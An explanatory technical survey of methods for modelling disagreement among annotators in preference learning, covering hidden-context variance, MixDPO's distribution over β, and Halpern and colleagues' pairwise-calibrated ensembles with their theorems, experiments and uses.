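An r² near 1 means that the answers themselves account for almost all the variation in scores. A lower value suggests that something else matters, such as who was choosing or which instruction they followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without telling the model which standard applied to each pair:

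| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With both versions, r² was lowest for the mixed data, so the method detected the conflict between the two standards. But a single r² value is hard to interpret, because the helpfulness data gave 0.89 or 0.63 depending on the version, and r² also falls when the answers in a dataset are closer in average quality. A developer with only the mixed data would have nothing to compare 0.53 with and couldn't tell from it what the hidden context was.

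The ranges can also make a preference model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its mean. On jailbreak prompts, this reduced how often the fixed-step model preferred the harmful reply from 32% to 13%, compared with 25% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. The fixed-step model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness choices stayed at 66%.

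This caution penalises any answer that divides people, whether or not it is harmful. In the college example, users' values for aid information have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 for the other content. Under a normal distribution, the bottom 1% lies below −7.3 for aid information and below −0.1 for the other content. Even a model that had learned these true values would therefore reject aid information, despite its higher average.

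The formula also treats the two answers' scores as independent. It can represent wide disagreement about each answer, but it can't represent that the people who like one are the same people who dislike the other.

### Differences in preference strength

People can agree on which answer is better but differ in how consistently they choose it. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, build this into DPO. Ordinary DPO predicts

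P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × D)

where D is the difference between the two answers' values of log(tuned probability / starting probability). The developer fixes β, often at 0.1. MixDPO gives β a probability distribution, averages the prediction over it, and learns the shape of the distribution during training.

Suppose β is 0.5 for half of the choices and 4 for the other half. When D is 1, the average prediction is 80%, and when D is 3, it is 91%. A fixed β of 2.25, the average of the two, would give 90% and 99.9%. The mixture assigns a higher probability to people choosing against a large difference, so such choices affect training less.

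The learned distribution was generally narrower on Anthropic's data than on the more diverse PRISM and Community Alignment, although the method received no information about the annotators. The method improved answers in some tests but not in others. Imai and colleagues compared tuned models with versions without preference training, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. For Pythia 2.8B on PRISM, the win rate was 51% with DPO, 60% with a lognormal distribution for β and 62% with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's data, the lognormal version was slightly better than DPO, but the gamma version lowered the win rate from 69% to 58% for Pythia and from 72% to 55% for a small Llama model.

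Because β is always positive, every value favours the same answer, so MixDPO can fit a 60–40 vote on boiled eggs only as a slight preference that everybody shares, not as two groups with strong and opposite tastes. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences, not their direction. They also report no measure of calibration. Their main measure for subgroups is how much more probable the tuned model makes the preferred answer than the rejected one, which can grow simply because the model becomes more extreme.

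*ResponseRank* uses annotators' response times and their level of agreement as evidence of preference strength, though both signals are noisy.

### Pairwise calibration

Representing opposite tastes takes a larger change. Halpern and colleagues, in work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, replace the single preference model with an ensemble, a set of preference models with weights that add up to 1. For each pair, every model in effect votes for the answer it scores higher:

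ensemble's share for A = total weight of the models that score A above B

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, this share equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Its error, ε, is the squared gap between the two shares, averaged over prompts and over pairs of answers sampled from the starting language model.

An ensemble of preference models can fit votes that no single set of scores can. In the earlier example of answer lengths, the best Bradley–Terry model missed the true 60% by about 3 points on every pair. An ensemble of two models, one for each of the annotators' two rankings, matches all three pairs exactly when the models are weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Three equally weighted models can reproduce the earlier Condorcet cycle, in which each answer beat the next by two to one.

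If each annotator ranks the answers consistently, an ensemble with one model per annotator matches their vote shares exactly. If some annotators are inconsistent, there may be no exact match. A consistent ranking can include at most two of the three preferences in a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), so the three vote shares from consistent rankings can't total more than 200%. No ensemble could therefore match shares of 70% each, which total 210%.

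### Four theorems about ensembles

One model per annotator would be far too many to train, so Halpern and colleagues ask how small an ensemble can be. Their first theorem shows that an exactly calibrated ensemble is hard to find, even for a single prompt with the vote share for every pair of answers known precisely. No algorithm can always find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The ensemble itself need not be enormous, since m(m − 1)/2 + 1 models are always enough for m answers, or 46 models for ten answers.

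Approximate calibration takes far fewer models. The second theorem shows that some ensemble of 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, has an error of at most ε. To prove this, the researchers imagine drawing k annotators at random and giving each an equally weighted model that copies their preferences. For any pair, the share of models that prefer one option then equals the share of sampled annotators who prefer it, so the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k). Since the average error across random draws is within this bound, at least one draw must be too.

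Because ε is a squared error, its square root gives the typical gap. Eight models are enough for a typical gap of about 18 percentage points, 25 for 10 points, and 100 for 5 points. These numbers don't depend on how many people or prompts there are. But the proof uses each annotator's complete preferences, which no dataset contains, so it shows that a good small ensemble exists but not how to find it.

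An ensemble could match the votes and still include a model that few people would endorse. The third theorem concerns such outliers. A model's disagreement is the chance that it and a random annotator favour different answers in a random pair. The model is an outlier if its disagreement is greater than

b × (lowest disagreement any model can have) + (b + 1) × √ε

where the developer chooses b, which must be at least 2. Outliers can hold at most 1/(b − 1) of the total weight, and the developer can remove them without raising the typical gap by more than that amount.

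Suppose the best model disagrees with a random annotator on 5% of pairs, the ensemble's typical gap is 1 point, and b is 11. Then an outlier is a model that disagrees on more than 67% of pairs. Outliers hold at most 10% of the weight, and removing them raises the typical gap to at most 11 points.

The guarantee is much weaker when people disagree more. In MultiPref, the majority's average share is 63%, so even a model that always sides with the majority disagrees with a random annotator 37% of the time. With b at 3, the threshold is above 100%, so no model can count as an outlier. The measure also can't distinguish a harmful view from one that is merely rare.

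The fourth theorem is about how well an ensemble fitted to a sample performs on new pairs. The number of pairs needed for a given precision grows slightly faster than the number of models. Having only a few votes per pair raises every ensemble's expected measured error by the same amount, so it still makes sense to choose the ensemble with the lowest measured error.

### Training one model at a time

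To build an ensemble in practice, Halpern and colleagues add models one by one:

1. Train a preference model on the vote shares, minimising the squared gap between each share and the model's Bradley–Terry prediction.
2. For every pair, subtract the ensemble's share from the annotators' share.
3. Train a new model on these differences, leaving the earlier models unchanged.
4. Add the new model, choose all the weights again to minimise the squared error, and return to step 2.

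Training stops after a set number of models or when the error on validation data no longer falls. If each pair appears in both orders, step 3 pushes the new model towards whichever answer has too little of the ensemble's weight, most strongly where the difference is largest.

Take two pairs of answers, with majorities of 90% and 60%. The first model favours the majority's answer in both, so the ensemble's share is 100% each time. That is 10 points too high for the first pair and 40 points too high for the second. The second model therefore gets a weak push towards the less popular answer in the first pair and a strong push in the second. Suppose it switches only on the second pair. The best weights are then 0.6 and 0.4. If a third model favours the less popular answer on the first pair only, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 match both votes:

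| Ensemble | Share for the 90% answer | Share for the 60% answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 100% | 100% | 0.085 |
| Two models | 100% | 60% | 0.005 |
| Three models | 90% | 60% | 0 |

In real training, however, each model scores thousands of pairs with one network, so its output on a single pair can't be changed independently of the others. The method is a heuristic, and none of the theorems guarantees that it finds the best small ensemble.

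### Experiments and their baseline

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, two to four models were enough for a lower squared error than the best possible single deterministic model. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

A deterministic model gives each pair a verdict, which counts as a prediction of 100%. The best one always picks the majority's answer. If a share m of annotators chose that answer, its squared error is (1 − m)². This is an easy baseline to beat. A model that predicts 50% for every pair, and so knows nothing about the answers, has an error of (m − 0.5)². The difference between the two errors is

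(1 − m)² − (m − 0.5)² = 0.75 − m

Predicting 50% everywhere therefore beats the best deterministic model whenever the majority's average share is below 75%. The last column of this table applies the formula to the four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Deterministic model's error minus error of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4, from people | 63% | 0.12 |
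| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5, from people | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10, from preference models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6, from people | 84% | −0.09 |

A model that always predicts 50% would pass the test on MultiPref and, narrowly, on HelpSteer2, so passing there doesn't show that an ensemble has learned which pairs people disagree about. The result on Reddit TL;DR is stronger evidence, because constant 50% predictions do clearly worse than the baseline on that dataset. Li and colleagues explain why a deterministic judge is at a disadvantage. Wherever people disagree, choosing one response with certainty gets a worse expected score than predicting the true vote share, under any strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

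A stronger baseline would be a single Bradley–Terry model trained on the vote shares. For the two pairs in the training example, it could predict the 90% and 60% shares exactly. Halpern and colleagues don't report this comparison, although they train the first model of every ensemble this way. When they evaluate the ensemble, they keep only which option that model prefers in each pair and discard its probabilities. The experiments therefore don't show that several models predict votes better than one.

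The stronger argument for an ensemble is that it can preserve disagreement through tuning. In the egg example, tuning with β at 0.1 turned a correct 60% prediction for firm yolks into a model that recommended them 98% of the time. Suppose instead that an ensemble has one preference model that clearly favours firm yolks, with a weight of 0.6, and another that clearly favours runny ones, with a weight of 0.4. The developer tunes a separate language model on each and uses the two in those proportions. Even with very hard tuning, 60% of the answers recommend a firm yolk.

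The match is worse with gentler tuning, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their definition suits hard tuning best. If each preference model scores its favourite one point higher, β is 1, and each language model started out giving both answers equally often, then each recommends its favourite 73% of the time and the firm yolk's overall share is 55%. A single preference model with β at 1 would have given exactly 60% in this case, but only because the starting model was evenly balanced.

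The researchers had each preference model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, as a substitute for tuning language models to test this. The rankings differed within every ensemble, and least on Reddit TL;DR. This is weak evidence of distinct viewpoints, because preference models that make unrelated mistakes would also rank answers differently. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, five models' top-ranked answers were all cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis. The candidate answers came from a single language model, which limits how much the top-ranked ones could differ.

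### What the votes leave undetermined

The method needs no information about who the annotators are, so it can't discover which groups exist. Suppose half of the annotators like firm yolks and half like runny ones, and half like formal answers and half like casual ones. The annotators who like firm yolks could all prefer formal answers, or they could all prefer casual ones. If annotators judge yolks and tone in separate pairs, every vote splits 50–50 in both cases.

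A calibrated ensemble might therefore contain a model that gives high scores to both firm yolks and formality, even if no real person prefers both. Halpern and colleagues say they aim to find any ensemble that matches the votes, not the true one. A model in the ensemble need not represent a real community, and its weight need not reflect a community's size.

Votes on pairs also don't determine what people would choose from a larger set. If votes split evenly on every pairing of a short, medium and long answer, the voters could be divided equally between two opposite rankings, with the medium answer second in both, or among all six possible rankings. An ensemble with one model per ranking would be perfectly calibrated on the pairs in either case, but only the six-model ensemble would include models that rank the medium answer first.

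Asking annotators to pick from three or more answers would help. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that best-of-three choices can identify almost all of the missing information, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured, as Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey of social choice and alignment. Community Alignment already records several people's choices among the same four answers, so researchers could test whether an ensemble predicts those choices as well as it predicts choices between two answers.

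### Ways to use an ensemble

Even with a perfectly calibrated ensemble, a developer still has to decide what to show a user. Halpern and colleagues describe several options for a developer who has tuned one language model for each preference model.

The system can collect an answer from every language model and show them together. A user who asks about eggs would get both cooking times. This suits advice and brainstorming, but it makes answers longer, and a view with a weight of 5% appears equal to one with 60% unless the system also shows the weights. The system could instead combine the answers into a consensus statement, but someone has to decide how to reconcile them.

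The system can also pick the language model that best matches what a user says they want. This could give people answers that suit them without training a model for each person. However, somebody would have to read many of each model's answers and describe its outlook, because the votes don't supply that description. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small ensemble partly because it limits personalisation, which they fear could reinforce people's existing views.

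The system can instead choose a language model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. Over many requests, the answers reflect less common tastes in proportion to their weights. The researchers consider this most useful for creative work such as stories and images, where a user loses little by getting an unusual answer.

Choosing at random doesn't always preserve minority tastes. The 2026 survey also describes maximal lotteries, which draw an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer would get more votes on average than the one drawn. In a Condorcet cycle of three answers with equal majorities, each answer has a one-third chance. But if one answer beats every other, even by 51 votes to 49, the lottery always picks it. On the egg question it would always recommend the firm yolk, whereas sampling from a calibrated ensemble would recommend the runny one 40%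 of the time.

On highly contested or sensitive subjects, Halpern and colleagues would often have the system give a neutral answer or decline, instead of reflecting the spread of opinion. They caution that declining too often makes a system less useful, and that an answer meant to be neutral can still have a hidden bias in how it frames the question.
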